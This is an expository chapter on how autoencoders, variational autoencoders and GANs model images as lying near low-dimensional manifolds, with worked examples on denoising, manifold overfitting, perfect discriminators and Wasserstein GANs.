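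Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method than the autoencoder, finds the perpendicular straight directions in which data vary most. An autoencoder without nonlinear operations keeps the same directions as PCA. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) introduces autoencoders through this linear case and attributes their advantage to the nonlinear layers, which can follow structure that PCA misses. PCA keeps the same directions for every image, but the useful directions on a curved manifold change from place to place. This is why even 20 straight directions could not fully capture the loop of car pictures in the first section.

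Although only the camera angle changes in those pictures, one latent number is too few to encode them. The pictures form a loop, and any continuous encoder that maps a loop to a line gives two different pictures the same code. Two numbers are enough, since a loop fits in a plane. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note in their 2024 survey that 2*d* + 1 latent numbers are enough for any *d*-dimensional manifold, while *d* are too few for a sphere. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) adds that the latent space preserves the manifold's structure if the latent dimension is large enough in this sense, the networks are flexible enough, and the training data cover the manifold well. Nobody knows whether any collection of photographs covers its manifold well enough.

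The extra latent numbers can let an autoencoder reconstruct points that lie off the data manifold. For example, if the data lie on a circle in the plane of the first two coordinates of three-dimensional space, an autoencoder whose encoder drops the third coordinate can reconstruct every point of the circle perfectly. But it also perfectly reconstructs every other point of the plane, including the centre of the circle, where there are no data. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that, in general, perfect reconstruction does not identify the manifold. The decoder can produce images off the manifold from codes that the encoder never uses, and some off-manifold images can pass through the autoencoder unchanged. Reconstruction error can therefore fail to detect unfamiliar images.

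### Contractive and denoising autoencoders

A narrow code is only one way to make an autoencoder discard information. In 2011 Rifai and colleagues introduced the contractive autoencoder, which has a penalty on how strongly the code reacts to the image:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - r(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x} \right\rVert_F^2\right].$$

Here $r(x) = g(f(x))$ is the reconstruction, and the second term sums the squared sensitivity of each number in the code to each pixel. On its own, this term would make the code the same for all images. The reconstruction term counteracts this only in directions where the training images differ from their neighbours, because the decoder needs a different code to reconstruct each image. The encoder therefore stays sensitive to changes along the manifold but becomes insensitive to changes perpendicular to it.

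The denoising autoencoder, which Vincent and colleagues had proposed in 2008, receives an image with random noise $\epsilon$ added and has to output the clean original:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - r(x + \epsilon)\rVert^2\right].$$

*What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (Alain and Bengio, 2012) showed that denoising and contractive autoencoders are closely related. Small noise $\epsilon$ shifts the output by roughly $\epsilon$ times the network's sensitivity. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared shift is $\sigma^2$ times the squared sensitivity, which is a contractive penalty with $\lambda = \sigma^2$. The only difference is that this penalty applies to the whole reconstruction instead of just the encoder.

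Neither method needs a bottleneck. In one experiment, Alain and Bengio trained a denoising autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units on points with only two coordinates. A network this wide could reconstruct clean inputs by copying them, but copying a noisy input leaves the noise in the output, so the network can reduce its error only by using some regularity in the data.

### The Alain–Bengio theorem

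Many different clean images could have produced a given noisy one. To minimise the average squared error, a denoiser has to output the average of these candidates, weighting each by how common it is and by how likely the noise was to turn it into the input. If the data are denser on the left of the input than on the right, the average lies to the left. Alain and Bengio proved that for small noise the best possible denoiser is

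$$r(x) \approx x + \sigma^2 \nabla \log p(x).$$

The second term is the noise variance times the score, so the output is the input plus a step towards more probable images. Near a manifold, that step leads back to the data. The autoencoder learns this step only from pairs of clean and noisy images, without computing a density.

In a two-dimensional example, normally distributed data have variance 1 along one axis and 0.0001 along the other, forming a streak about a hundred times as long as it is wide. Adding noise of variance 0.01 in both directions raises the variance along the streak to 1.01. Since 1 of that comes from the data, the best denoiser keeps 1/1.01, or 99%, of a point's displacement from the centre in that direction. Across the streak, the variance rises to 0.0101, of which only 0.0001 comes from the data, so the denoiser keeps 1%. It therefore moves the point (0.5, 0.5) to about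 (0.495, 0.005), almost straight back onto the streak.

The small-noise formula is badly wrong in this example. Across the streak, the score at a displacement $x$ is $-x/0.0001$, so the formula gives $x - 100x = -99x$, a point far away on the other side. The formula holds only when the noise is much weaker than the thickness of the data, and data exactly on a manifold have no thickness and no density in pixel space. Replacing $p$ with $p_\sigma$, the density of the noisy data, makes the formula exact at every noise level. Across the streak, it then multiplies $x$ by the correct factor, 1 − 0.01/0.0101, or about 1%.

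The two fractions that the denoiser keeps, 100/101 and 1/101, add up to 1. This sum is the streak's effective dimension at this noise level. Guth and colleagues measured the same quantity for photographs, averaged over the data. When the noise variance is 0.000001, the noise is small even compared with the streak's width, so the fractions add up to 1.99 and the streak counts as two-dimensional.

Along each direction, PCA keeps either all of a displacement or none of it, and it uses the same directions for every image, whereas a denoiser keeps a fraction between 0 and 1 and can use different directions for different images. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* describes the best denoiser as a soft projection onto the manifold. Its output is a weighted average of points on the manifold, with the most weight on those nearest the input. This output changes quickly when the input moves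 along the manifold and slowly when the input moves across it.

The displacement $r(x) - x$ can also vanish where there are no data. If the data lie along a spiral, for example, the pulls towards two neighbouring arms cancel halfway between them. Alain and Bengio used this to reject an earlier interpretation that low reconstruction error means high probability. The error measures how steep the log density is, so it is low at minima of the density as well as at maxima.

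Their experiments used small artificial datasets. For a one-dimensional density on a grid of 1,000 points, the estimated score approached the true one as the noise level $\sigma$ fell from 1.00 to 0.06. For a spiral in the plane, they trained the network several times on 10,000 points and published the two results that looked best. The arrows in these plots point to the nearest part of the spiral, which illustrates the theorem but doesn't test it, because the plots were chosen for how they looked.

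### Variational autoencoders

A plain autoencoder cannot generate new images, because nothing in its training indicates which codes are realistic. The variational autoencoder (VAE) fixes this by making the codes follow a known distribution. For each image the encoder outputs a mean and a width for every latent number, and the decoder receives a code $z$ drawn at random from the bell curves that these describe. The loss is

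$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert x - g(z)\rVert^2}{2\gamma} + \frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi\gamma)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big),$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values and $\gamma$ is the variance of the pixel noise that the model assumes around each decoded image. The last term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the code's distribution $q(z|x)$ is from a standard bell curve. After training, one draws a code from the standard bell curve and decodes it.

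For a latent number with mean $\mu$ and width $s$, the divergence is $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \log s^2)$. A latent number with mean 0 and width 1 for every image adds nothing to the loss and carries no information. One with mean 1 and width 0.1 adds about 2.3, so it reduces the total loss only if it lowers the reconstruction term by more than that. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues report a proof by Dai and Wipf that a VAE can reconstruct the manifold perfectly with only as many latent numbers as the manifold has dimensions, which suggests that the others will revert to pure noise. The proof assumes that the whole manifold can be flattened out smoothly, which rules out loops such as the one formed by the car pictures.

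VAE samples tend to be blurred, largely because of the squared-error loss. A VAE encodes each image as a random spread of codes, and the spreads of similar images overlap. A single code can therefore stand for several images, and the decoder minimises its expected error by outputting their average. Suppose a sharp edge between black and white is equally likely to be in any of five neighbouring positions, with four pixels between the first and the last. The average image matches none of the five real images. It is a ramp with brightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and its expected squared error is 0.8. Even the best sharp edge, the one in the middle position, has an expected error of 1.2.

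The decoder can also handle this ambiguity by outputting one of the possible images at random, with the right probabilities, instead of their average. *Distributional Autoencoders Know the Score* (Leban, 2025) proves two results about the ideal form of such an autoencoder. First, in the directions in which the code changes, the score at a point depends only on where the point lies relative to the centre of all the data that share its code, and on how spread out and how probable those data are. Second, if the encoder can describe a *K*-dimensional manifold with its first *K* numbers, the remaining numbers carry no further information about the data. The two theorems apply to slightly different versions of the loss, and the experiments use a bell curve, a mixture of three bell curves and a benchmark from molecular chemistry, all far simpler than photographs.

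### Manifold overfitting

A VAE shares a second weakness with other models that maximise the probability density of the training data. Its assumed pixel noise gives every point in pixel space a positive density, but data on a manifold have no density over pixel space. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues called the resulting failure manifold overfitting in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022). The model learns where the manifold is but not how the data are distributed on it.

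In the circle example from the first section, the data are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and a model spreads its probability over a thin ring of width *w*. A correct model puts half the probability in each half of the ring, where the density is 0.5/(π*w*). A bad model puts 90% in the left half and 10% in the right, so half the data get a density of 0.9/(π*w*) and half get 0.1/(π*w*). Its score, the average log density, is log(0.3/(π*w*)), which is 0.51 below the correct model's. But the bad model scores the same as the correct one if its ring is three fifths as wide, and higher if its ring is narrower than that. Both models' scores can increase without limit because the rings can be made arbitrarily thin.

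In the 2022 paper, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that for any manifold and any wrong distribution on it, there is a sequence of models whose density grows without limit everywhere on the manifold while their samples come to follow the wrong distribution. Held-out test images do not expose the problem, because they lie on the same manifold and also get enormous densities. The theorem does not imply that training has to follow such a sequence, but the 2024 survey cites evidence that ordinary training does not reliably avoid them.

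Real photographs have some thickness from camera noise, so their likelihood does have a maximum, but the imbalance remains in the VAE loss. When $\gamma$ has its best value, which is the average squared error per pixel value, the first two terms of the loss equal $\frac{D}{2}(1 + \log 2\pi\gamma)$. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 pixel values, halving the reconstruction error therefore lowers the loss by 1,536 × log 2, or about 1,065. Giving one of the ten classes 1% of the probability instead of 10%, and dividing the rest evenly among the others, raises the average loss by only about 0.14, so a slight improvement in sharpness can outweigh the near-disappearance of a whole class.

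According to the survey, the best VAEs for images treat each pixel as a choice between separate brightness levels. The model then assigns probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so the likelihood cannot grow without limit.

### Modelling the codes

The 2022 paper's remedy is to learn the surface and the distribution on it separately. An autoencoder first learns the surface. Its weights are then frozen, and a second generative model learns the distribution of the training images' codes. To generate a new image, the method draws a code from the second model and decodes it with the autoencoder's decoder.

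If the manifold is three quarters of a circle, one latent number, the position along the arc, is enough to reconstruct it perfectly. The codes fill an interval of the number line, where they have an ordinary, finite density. A second model that puts 90% of the probability in the wrong half still scores 0.51 too low, but it can no longer compensate by narrowing a ring, so maximising likelihood leads to the right distribution. The same step can also provide a probability density for the images of a GAN, which has none of its own.

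Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that the two steps together recover the true distribution if reconstruction is perfect and the latent space has exactly as many dimensions as the manifold. These conditions can conflict. A circle is one-dimensional, but reconstructing it perfectly requires two latent numbers. Its codes then form a loop in a plane, where a second model can overfit just as the first one did. Also, no single number of latent dimensions fits all photographs. The survey argues that the method should still help, because the latent space has far fewer surplus dimensions than pixel space.

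The survey also connects reconstruction error to the quality of the generated images. If the second model matches the distribution of the codes, the generated images have the same distribution as the reconstructions. Pairing each real image with its reconstruction is then one way to match the real distribution to the generated one, and the average distance between paired images is the average reconstruction error. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is the smallest average distance that any such pairing can achieve, so it is at most the average reconstruction error. A rare kind of image barely affects this average, however badly the autoencoder reconstructs it.

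Latent diffusion, the best-known two-step method, trains a regularised autoencoder and then a diffusion model on the codes. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues compared it with ordinary diffusion on CIFAR-10, using 256 latent numbers instead of 3,072 pixel values. The learned score grew extremely large in pixel space near the end of generation, when little noise was left, but behaved much better in latent space.

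Their explanation is that fewer directions lead off the manifold in latent space. When the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average squared score per dimension is roughly $1/\sigma^2$ times the share of directions that lead off the manifold. If CIFAR-10 had only the 26 dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated, that share would fall only from 99% in pixel space to 90% in latent space. With 200 dimensions, it would fall from 93% to 22%. So either photographs have far more dimensions than the nearest-neighbour estimates, or the autoencoder's training spreads the codes into directions that are not needed to represent the images.

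According to *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold*, from late 2026, the strongest image generators still work in the latent space of a pretrained autoencoder. These autoencoders are trained with extra losses, including a GAN-style discriminator and a comparison of visual features, which discourage the blur that squared error produces. Working on short codes also takes less computation than working on full images. But every image comes out of the decoder, so details that the decoder cannot produce never appear, however good the diffusion model is.

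But the autoencoder is no longer essential. The same paper describes a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, without any pretrained parts, and reaches an FID of 1.48 on ImageNet images 256 pixels wide and 1.55 on those 512 pixels wide. The model still passes each image patch through a narrow layer, so the bottleneck is now inside the diffusion network.

### Distances between codes

Reconstruction error does not determine how the codes are arranged. If the encoder cubes one of its latent numbers and the decoder takes the cube root, every reconstruction stays the same, but values of 0.1, 1 and 2 become 0.001, 1 and 8. *Manifold-Matching Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point, and *Mathematics of Data Science* notes that similar images need not get similar codes unless the training encourages it. Without such a constraint, the distance between two codes is an unreliable measure of how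 different the images are.

*Manifold-Matching Autoencoders* adds a term to the loss that makes distances between codes match a chosen set of reference distances. A straight line can cut through the space between parts of a curved surface, while a path along the surface goes around it, so the same network trained on the same data arranges its codes differently depending on which distance is used.

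*Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) examines an autoencoder trained to preserve distances and keep the latent surface as flat as possible. The data are pictures of a toy cow from different viewpoints, each with 49,152 pixel values. Three numbers describe a rotation in space, but the codes occupy six of the 16 latent dimensions, because the set of rotations closes up on itself and does not fit into three dimensions without overlapping. Training required the exact rotation in every picture, which nobody has for ordinary photographs.

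Koulakis and Seibold measured the distortion inside a β-VAE, a VAE that gives extra weight to the divergence term, using image sets with known geometry, including the dSprites shapes. In deeper layers the manifolds curved more sharply and their reach shrank, so separate parts of a manifold came closer to touching. Different classes moved further apart as the layers approached the latent code. Koulakis and Seibold suggest that the network prioritises separating classes over preserving the simple changes in position and size within each class.

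They also measured the largest distance from any true test picture to the surface the β-VAE had learned. On dSprites, whose shapes vary in four ways, this error shrank no faster than in inverse proportion to about the fourth root of the number of training pictures, so halving it would take at least 16 times as many pictures. They used standard settings and only three repetitions, so a better-tuned network might improve faster. But dSprites contains clean drawings of three shapes, and photographs vary in many more ways.

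### Away from the training images

The Alain–Bengio theorem describes an ideal denoiser with unlimited data and capacity. A real network learns only from the noisy points used in training, which lie close to the training images. Its output at any other point does not affect the training loss, and Alain and Bengio acknowledge that the correct output there is undefined.

In one spiral experiment, a network trained with very weak noise learned the right behaviour near the spiral. Further out, the arrows from points to their reconstructions were unreliable, and such arrows can converge on a false resting point where there are no data. Stronger noise usually fixes this because it sends training points further out, but it also blurs the density that the network learns. Diffusion models avoid this trade-off by training at many noise levels.

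Even strong noise covers the surroundings of an image in pixel space very unevenly. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of 150,528 pixel values moves an image a distance of almost exactly 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39, every time. The direction is random, so it is nearly perpendicular to any given pattern. An attacker's change to an image follows a particular pattern, so training with this noise includes practically no examples of it. This is a weakness of defences that use an autoencoder to clean manipulated images.

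*Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) lists gaps between classes among the general properties of data. An ideal denoiser would move a point in such a gap towards one class or the other, or, near the midpoint, to a weighted average of the two. Training also provides few or no examples in these gaps, and the theorem does not guarantee what a trained network will output there.

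## How GANs learn a low-dimensional surface of images

Autoencoders blur fine detail because their loss compares each image with its own reconstruction. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) replaced this fixed measure of error with a discriminator, a network that learns alongside the generator. They likened the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator can produce a sharp image that matches no particular photograph without penalty if the discriminator classifies it as real.

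### The GAN objective

The generator $G$ turns a latent code $z$, drawn at random from a fixed distribution such as a bell curve, into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

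Training adjusts the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator outputs 0.9 for a real image and 0.2 for a generated one, the pair contributes log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33, to $V$. If the discriminator cannot distinguish the two, its best output is 0.5 for both, which contributes about −1.39.

One round of training has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of random latent codes and generate an image from each.
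2. Draw a batch of real images of the same size from the training set.
3. Compute $V$ on the two batches and change the discriminator's weights slightly in the direction that raises it.
4. Draw new latent codes, pass the resulting images through the discriminator, and work backwards through both networks to find how each of the generator's weights affects $V$.
5. Change the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers $V$, leaving the discriminator as it is.

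The first three steps can run several times before the last two, but Goodfellow and colleagues ran them once per round because this took the least computation. The generator never receives a real image and learns about photographs only from the discriminator's gradient. For each pixel of a generated image, the gradient indicates whether a brighter or darker value would make the discriminator more likely to classify the image as real.

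For a fixed generator whose images have density $p_g$, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

For an image three times as probable among real images as among generated ones, the optimal discriminator outputs 0.75. With this discriminator, $V$ equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. This divergence is the average of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one from each distribution to an even mixture of the two. It is zero when the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, log 2, when they do not overlap. The ideal generator therefore reproduces the data distribution exactly.

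Goodfellow and colleagues prove that training reaches this ideal if the generator can represent any distribution and the discriminator is the best possible one in every round. Real networks meet neither condition, and training two networks against each other may not settle. Weng (2019), in *From GAN to WGAN*, gives an example with two numbers, where one player changes $x$ to lower the product $xy$ and the other changes $y$ to raise it. The balance point is (0, 0), but if both players take steps of size 0.1 at the same time, they spiral away from it, and after 100 steps they are 64% further away than at the start. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) proves that simultaneous gradient steps also fail to settle in a minimal GAN with one weight in each network.

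### The dimension of a generator's range

Generators usually have far fewer random inputs than outputs. The progressive GAN, a face generator, turns 512 random numbers into about three million pixel values. Smaller GANs often start from about 100 random numbers.

A typical layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants and replaces negative results with zero. Within a small region of latent space, the same results are negative for every code, so the network reduces to one linear formula, $G(z) = Az + b$. With 100 latent numbers, the matrix $A$ has 100 columns, so every image from this region is the fixed image $b$ plus a weighted sum of the same 100 patterns. These images lie on a flat piece of at most 100 dimensions. Other regions have different patterns, so the range is a patchwork of flat pieces, like a creased sheet of paper, and adding pixels or layers cannot raise its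 dimension above 100.

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) prove the same limit in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* for networks that use smooth, steadily increasing operations instead of the cut-off at zero. They note that the result depends on how networks are built, because a continuous function can raise the dimension of a set. For example, a Peano curve, the limit of a sequence of ever more tightly folded curves, passes through every point of a square.

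The limit is the total number of a generator's random inputs. StyleGAN, a later family of face generators, takes a code of 512 numbers but also adds random noise inside its layers, so its range can have more than 512 dimensions.

This limit is consistent with a recent theorem that seems to contradict it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Deep Generative Models* that a generator can approximate data on a manifold as closely as one likes from any number of random inputs, even one. Their generator folds its range so that it passes within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of every point of the manifold, like a pen line drawn back and forth across a square. To come within 0.01 of every point of a square with sides 1 unit long, the line must be about 50 units long, because it covers a strip only 0.02 wide. In a cube it must be about 3,200 units long. The line still has one dimension and no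 area, so it misses almost every point, although it comes close to all of them.

When the generator has no more inputs than the manifold has dimensions, the width of the network that does this folding in the proof grows faster than exponentially as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Nobody has proved that the network must be this large, but small simulations show the same pattern. To spread points evenly over a square, Wang and colleagues needed two hidden layers of 10 units with two random inputs, but five layers of 200 units with one. For the surface of a cylinder, they used three layers of 25 units with two inputs and seven layers of 250 with one. They also note that the theorem does not guarantee that training can find such a network.

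Trained GANs also don't behave as if their ranges were tightly folded. Small changes to a GAN's latent code mostly produce small, orderly changes to the picture. With a tightly folded range, a steady movement through latent space would sweep back and forth across many kinds of image, and two similar images could lie on neighbouring folds and have very different latent codes. The check on BigGAN's basenji pictures, which gave about 10 dimensions for 10 free inputs, also fits a gently curved range.

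### Perfect discriminators

A low-dimensional range causes trouble in training, because two low-dimensional surfaces hardly ever overlap. Two lines in a room usually miss each other, and two sheets of paper that cross share only a line, which has no area. In general, surfaces of *a* and *b* dimensions in a *D*-dimensional space meet in a set of *a* + *b* − *D* dimensions, or not at all if this is negative. BigGAN's range has at most 128 dimensions in a pixel space of 49,152. Even if photographs formed a manifold of 1,000 dimensions, the two surfaces would normally miss each other. Two surfaces can coincide, and training aims for this, but Arjovsky and Bottou prove that an arbitrarily small random shift is enough to destroy the match.

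It follows that a perfect discriminator exists. It outputs 1 for almost every real image and 0 for almost every generated one, however good the generated images look. It is also constant in a small neighbourhood of almost every one of these images. A constant function has zero gradient, so it gives the generator no information about how to make its images more realistic. If a discriminator and its gradient together differ from the perfect one by at most $\varepsilon$, the generator's gradient is smaller than $M\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, where $M$ measures how sensitive the images are to the generator's weights. So training the discriminator for longer weakens the generator's gradient.

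Arjovsky and Bottou tested this on DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. In some runs the discriminator reached 100% accuracy in under 50 updates, even when the generator had trained for 25 passes and its images looked good. After 4,000 updates, the generator's gradient had shrunk by as much as five orders of magnitude.

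The experiment is better evidence that the gradient vanishes than that low dimensionality is the cause. A discriminator could also have reached perfect accuracy by detecting some flaw common to all of DCGAN's pictures, even if neither set of images was low-dimensional.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen that the generator learns slowly when the discriminator confidently rejects its images. To fix this, they trained the generator to raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of lowering $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$. The discriminator computes the probability that an image is real from a raw score. If that probability is 0.001 for a generated image, a small increase in the score changes the original loss by only 0.001 times the increase, but changes the new one by 0.999 times it. This "non-saturating" loss became standard in practice.

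When Arjovsky and Bottou repeated their experiment with the non-saturating loss, the gradients grew instead of vanishing, but they also became noisier, and following them made the images worse. They prove that the generator's updates have infinite variance if the discriminator's errors are pure random noise, though they acknowledge that this assumption is too strong. They also show that this loss heavily penalises unrealistic images but barely penalises failing to generate some kinds of image, which encourages mode dropping.

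### Two parallel lines

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates the problem with two parallel lines. The real data are spread evenly along a vertical line of length 1 at horizontal position 0. The generator produces points spread evenly along an identical line at horizontal position $\theta$. Its only adjustable weight is $\theta$, which must reach 0 for the generated points to match the real data.

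For any $\theta$ other than 0, the lines do not overlap. An even mixture of the two distributions has half the density of the real data everywhere on the line of real data, so the divergence from the real data to the mixture is log 2. The same holds for the generated line. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average of the two, which is also log 2, or about 0.69. It has this value whether the lines are a kilometre or a nanometre apart, and drops to 0 only when they coincide. Its slope is zero everywhere else, so it never shows which way to move the generated line.

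The Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over all ways of pairing points of the two distributions, does depend on the gap. Every point has to move sideways by $|\theta|$, so the distance is $|\theta|$. It falls steadily as the lines approach each other, and its slope always gives the direction that brings them closer.

| Distance between the lines | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance |
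|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

But ordinary GANs can still work on this kind of problem. In *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), Fedus, Rosca and colleagues trained a GAN on it with the non-saturating loss, and the generated line moved onto the real one. The divergence describes a perfect discriminator. A real discriminator gets only a few updates per round, five in these experiments, and its score still slopes between the lines. The GAN did worse with 100 discriminator updates per round, and its fit could also get worse when the lines lay in a higher-dimensional space.

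### Wasserstein GANs

Computing the Wasserstein distance directly would mean finding the best way to pair up two huge sets of images. A classical theorem provides an equivalent formula:

$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \max_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[f(x)],$$

where $f$ can be any function whose value changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. For the parallel lines with $\theta$ above 0, the best choice is minus the horizontal position. It gives real points a score of 0 and generated points a score of $-\theta$, a difference of $\theta$, and it slopes evenly all the way from one line to the other.

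A Wasserstein GAN replaces the discriminator with a critic, a network that learns $f$ and outputs a score instead of a probability. The limit on the critic's steepness prevents it from becoming a sudden step between real and generated images, so it can train for longer without its gradient vanishing. Arjovsky and colleagues updated the critic five times for every generator update and enforced the limit by keeping each of the critic's weights between −0.01 and 0.01. They called this "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint" (a limit on steepness). *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaced the weight limits with a penalty on the critic's gradient when its length differs from 1, measured at random points on straight lines between real and generated images.

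Wasserstein GANs produced good images, but probably not because they minimise the Wasserstein distance. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that critics that estimate the distance between two batches more accurately lead to worse images. One cause is that the distance compares images pixel by pixel. Two unrelated photographs of faces differ in nearly every pixel, and a blurred average face is closer to both than they are to each other. In the paper's tests, batches of real images scored worse on this distance than batches of blurred cluster centres, so a generator that minimised the distance between batches would learn to produce blurred images. Larger batches would reduce the problem, but an accurate estimate would need impractically many images.

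The benefit seems to come from keeping the discriminator smooth. Fedus and colleagues added the same gradient penalties to non-saturating GANs, where the Wasserstein argument does not apply, and the pictures improved in quality and variety. Stanczuk and colleagues also cite a large comparison in which ordinary GANs with well-chosen settings did about as well as Wasserstein GANs. So the parallel lines example explains why a perfect discriminator is useless, but not why Wasserstein GANs succeeded.

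### Images near a manifold

In Arjovsky and Bottou's argument, both real and generated images lie on low-dimensional manifolds. Shannon (2020), in *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*, objects that sensor noise moves photographs slightly off such a manifold, and that adding imperceptible noise to the data would ensure this. With such noise, the real distribution has a positive density everywhere in pixel space.

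This does not solve the GAN's problem, because the generator's range is still thin. A discriminator can be perfect without learning anything about photographs, by outputting "fake" in a tiny sliver around the range, where almost no real images fall, and "real" everywhere else. Shannon argues that training therefore rewards the discriminator for finding details that may be invisible to people, and the generator for altering those details slightly to avoid detection. The generator's range also has zero probability under the real distribution, so a real photograph practically never lies exactly on it.

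Adding random noise at every level of the generator, including its output, removes the mathematical problem by spreading the generated images over all of pixel space. Arjovsky and Bottou had proposed a similar remedy: adding noise to both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator. In the example of the parallel lines, sideways noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.69 to about 0.03 at a distance of 0.05, and to about 0.005 at a distance of 0.02, so its slope can guide training again. The noise also hides details smaller than the noise level, so Arjovsky and Bottou suggest reducing it gradually during training.

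For most purposes, whether an image lies on the surface a GAN learns or only near it matters less than it seems. A GAN without output noise models a thick, uneven layer of images as a thin surface. That surface can run through the middle of the layer and still miss every photograph by a small distance.

### Evidence of real structure

Researchers cite four kinds of evidence that trained GANs capture the structure of real images. We can judge how much each one proves by considering a hypothetical face generator that never produces a hat, even though some people in its training photographs wear one.

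The first test is interpolation. Goodfellow and colleagues decoded points along a straight line between two latent codes, and the digits changed gradually from a 1 to a 5 or from a 7 to a 1. The gradual change is not itself evidence of learning, because every such network is continuous even before training, but the intermediate pictures also mostly looked like handwriting. If the generator had only stored its training pictures, we would expect sudden switches between them or two pictures overlaid. The hatless generator would pass this test easily, because every picture along any path through its latent space shows a bare head.

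Second, some latent directions change one recognisable attribute. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce looked for the directions in which a small step changes the image most. In BigGAN, the strongest directions changed which way an animal's head pointed, its size and its distance, and weaker ones changed the background or shading. Three generators trained on faces all had strong directions for head angle, sex and age. The strongest directions at one point in latent space also tend to be strong elsewhere, so the same step usually has a similar effect on different images. This suggests that the generator has learned general ways that images vary.

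The attributes are less clear-cut than they look in the pictures. Wang and Ponce showed pictures from four generators to 185 people, who noticed a change 93.5% of the time for the strongest directions and 48.5% of the time for the weakest. But participants found changes along the strongest directions no easier to describe than changes along random directions perpendicular to them. Another limit is that a search of latent space can find only the variation that the generator produces. The hatless generator has no direction for hats, and its directions for age and head angle don't show that hats are missing.

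The third is inversion, a search for a latent code that reproduces a given photograph. The search starts from some code $z$ and adjusts it to reduce the difference between $G(z)$ and the photograph. Wang and Ponce used their strongest directions to improve an existing search method, which then found closer matches for both ImageNet photographs and BigGAN's own pictures. Generated pictures are a useful control because each one has an exact code, so any remaining error comes from the search. With a real photograph, a poor match can mean either that the search failed or that $G$ cannot produce a similar image.

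Of the four, only inversion could reveal that the generator leaves out hats, and only if someone tried it on a photograph of a hat. A good match does not prove that the generator models the photograph well, however. If a generator takes 512 independent, normally distributed numbers, nearly all its random codes have a length close to √512, or about 23. A search may find a code of length 40, which random sampling would practically never produce. A flexible enough generator can also match images that are nothing like photographs. Wang and Ponce describe one generator with 4,096 latent numbers that can fit arbitrary patterns, although its own pictures are not very realistic. A good match is therefore stronger evidence if the same generator fails to match images that are not photographs.

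The fourth is the geometry of latent space. Wang and Ponce counted how many directions account for nearly all the change in the image when the latent code moves slightly. They measured change with a pretrained network that roughly matches human judgements of similarity. Comparing pixels directly gave much the same geometry. StyleGAN has two latent spaces because it first transforms its 512 random numbers into 512 others, then builds the image from those.

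| Generator | Latent numbers | Directions for 99% of squared change | Directions for 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 256 | 10 | 224 |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 512 | 57 | 450 |
| StyleGAN, faces, first latent space | 512 | 12 | 84 |
| StyleGAN, faces, second latent space | 512 | 124 | 507 |

BigGAN's input in this analysis is 256 numbers, 128 of which describe the class of object. Ten of the 256 directions dominate, which is consistent with images that vary mainly in a few ways. Randomly shuffling BigGAN's weights makes the directions more equal, so training produces much of the imbalance.

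These counts do not measure the intrinsic dimension of photographs. They depend heavily on the cut-off, and the two StyleGAN rows differ by a factor of ten at 99% even though they describe the same generator. Wang and Ponce also mention theoretical work on simpler networks in which gradient descent creates this kind of imbalance. They link their counts to the dimension of real images only by assuming that the GAN represents the data faithfully, which is the point in question. The hatless generator could have the same orderly geometry as a complete one.

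Together, the four kinds of evidence make it unlikely that GANs merely store training images. They support the claim that a GAN's range follows the real images closely in the regions it covers, but none of them measures how much of the data the range covers.

### GANs and diffusion models in 2026

By late 2026, diffusion models had replaced GANs as the leading image generators. Their training avoids many of the problems described above. A diffusion model learns to predict a known target, so it doesn't have to be balanced against a second network. It also trains on noisy images, much as Arjovsky and Bottou recommended for GANs.

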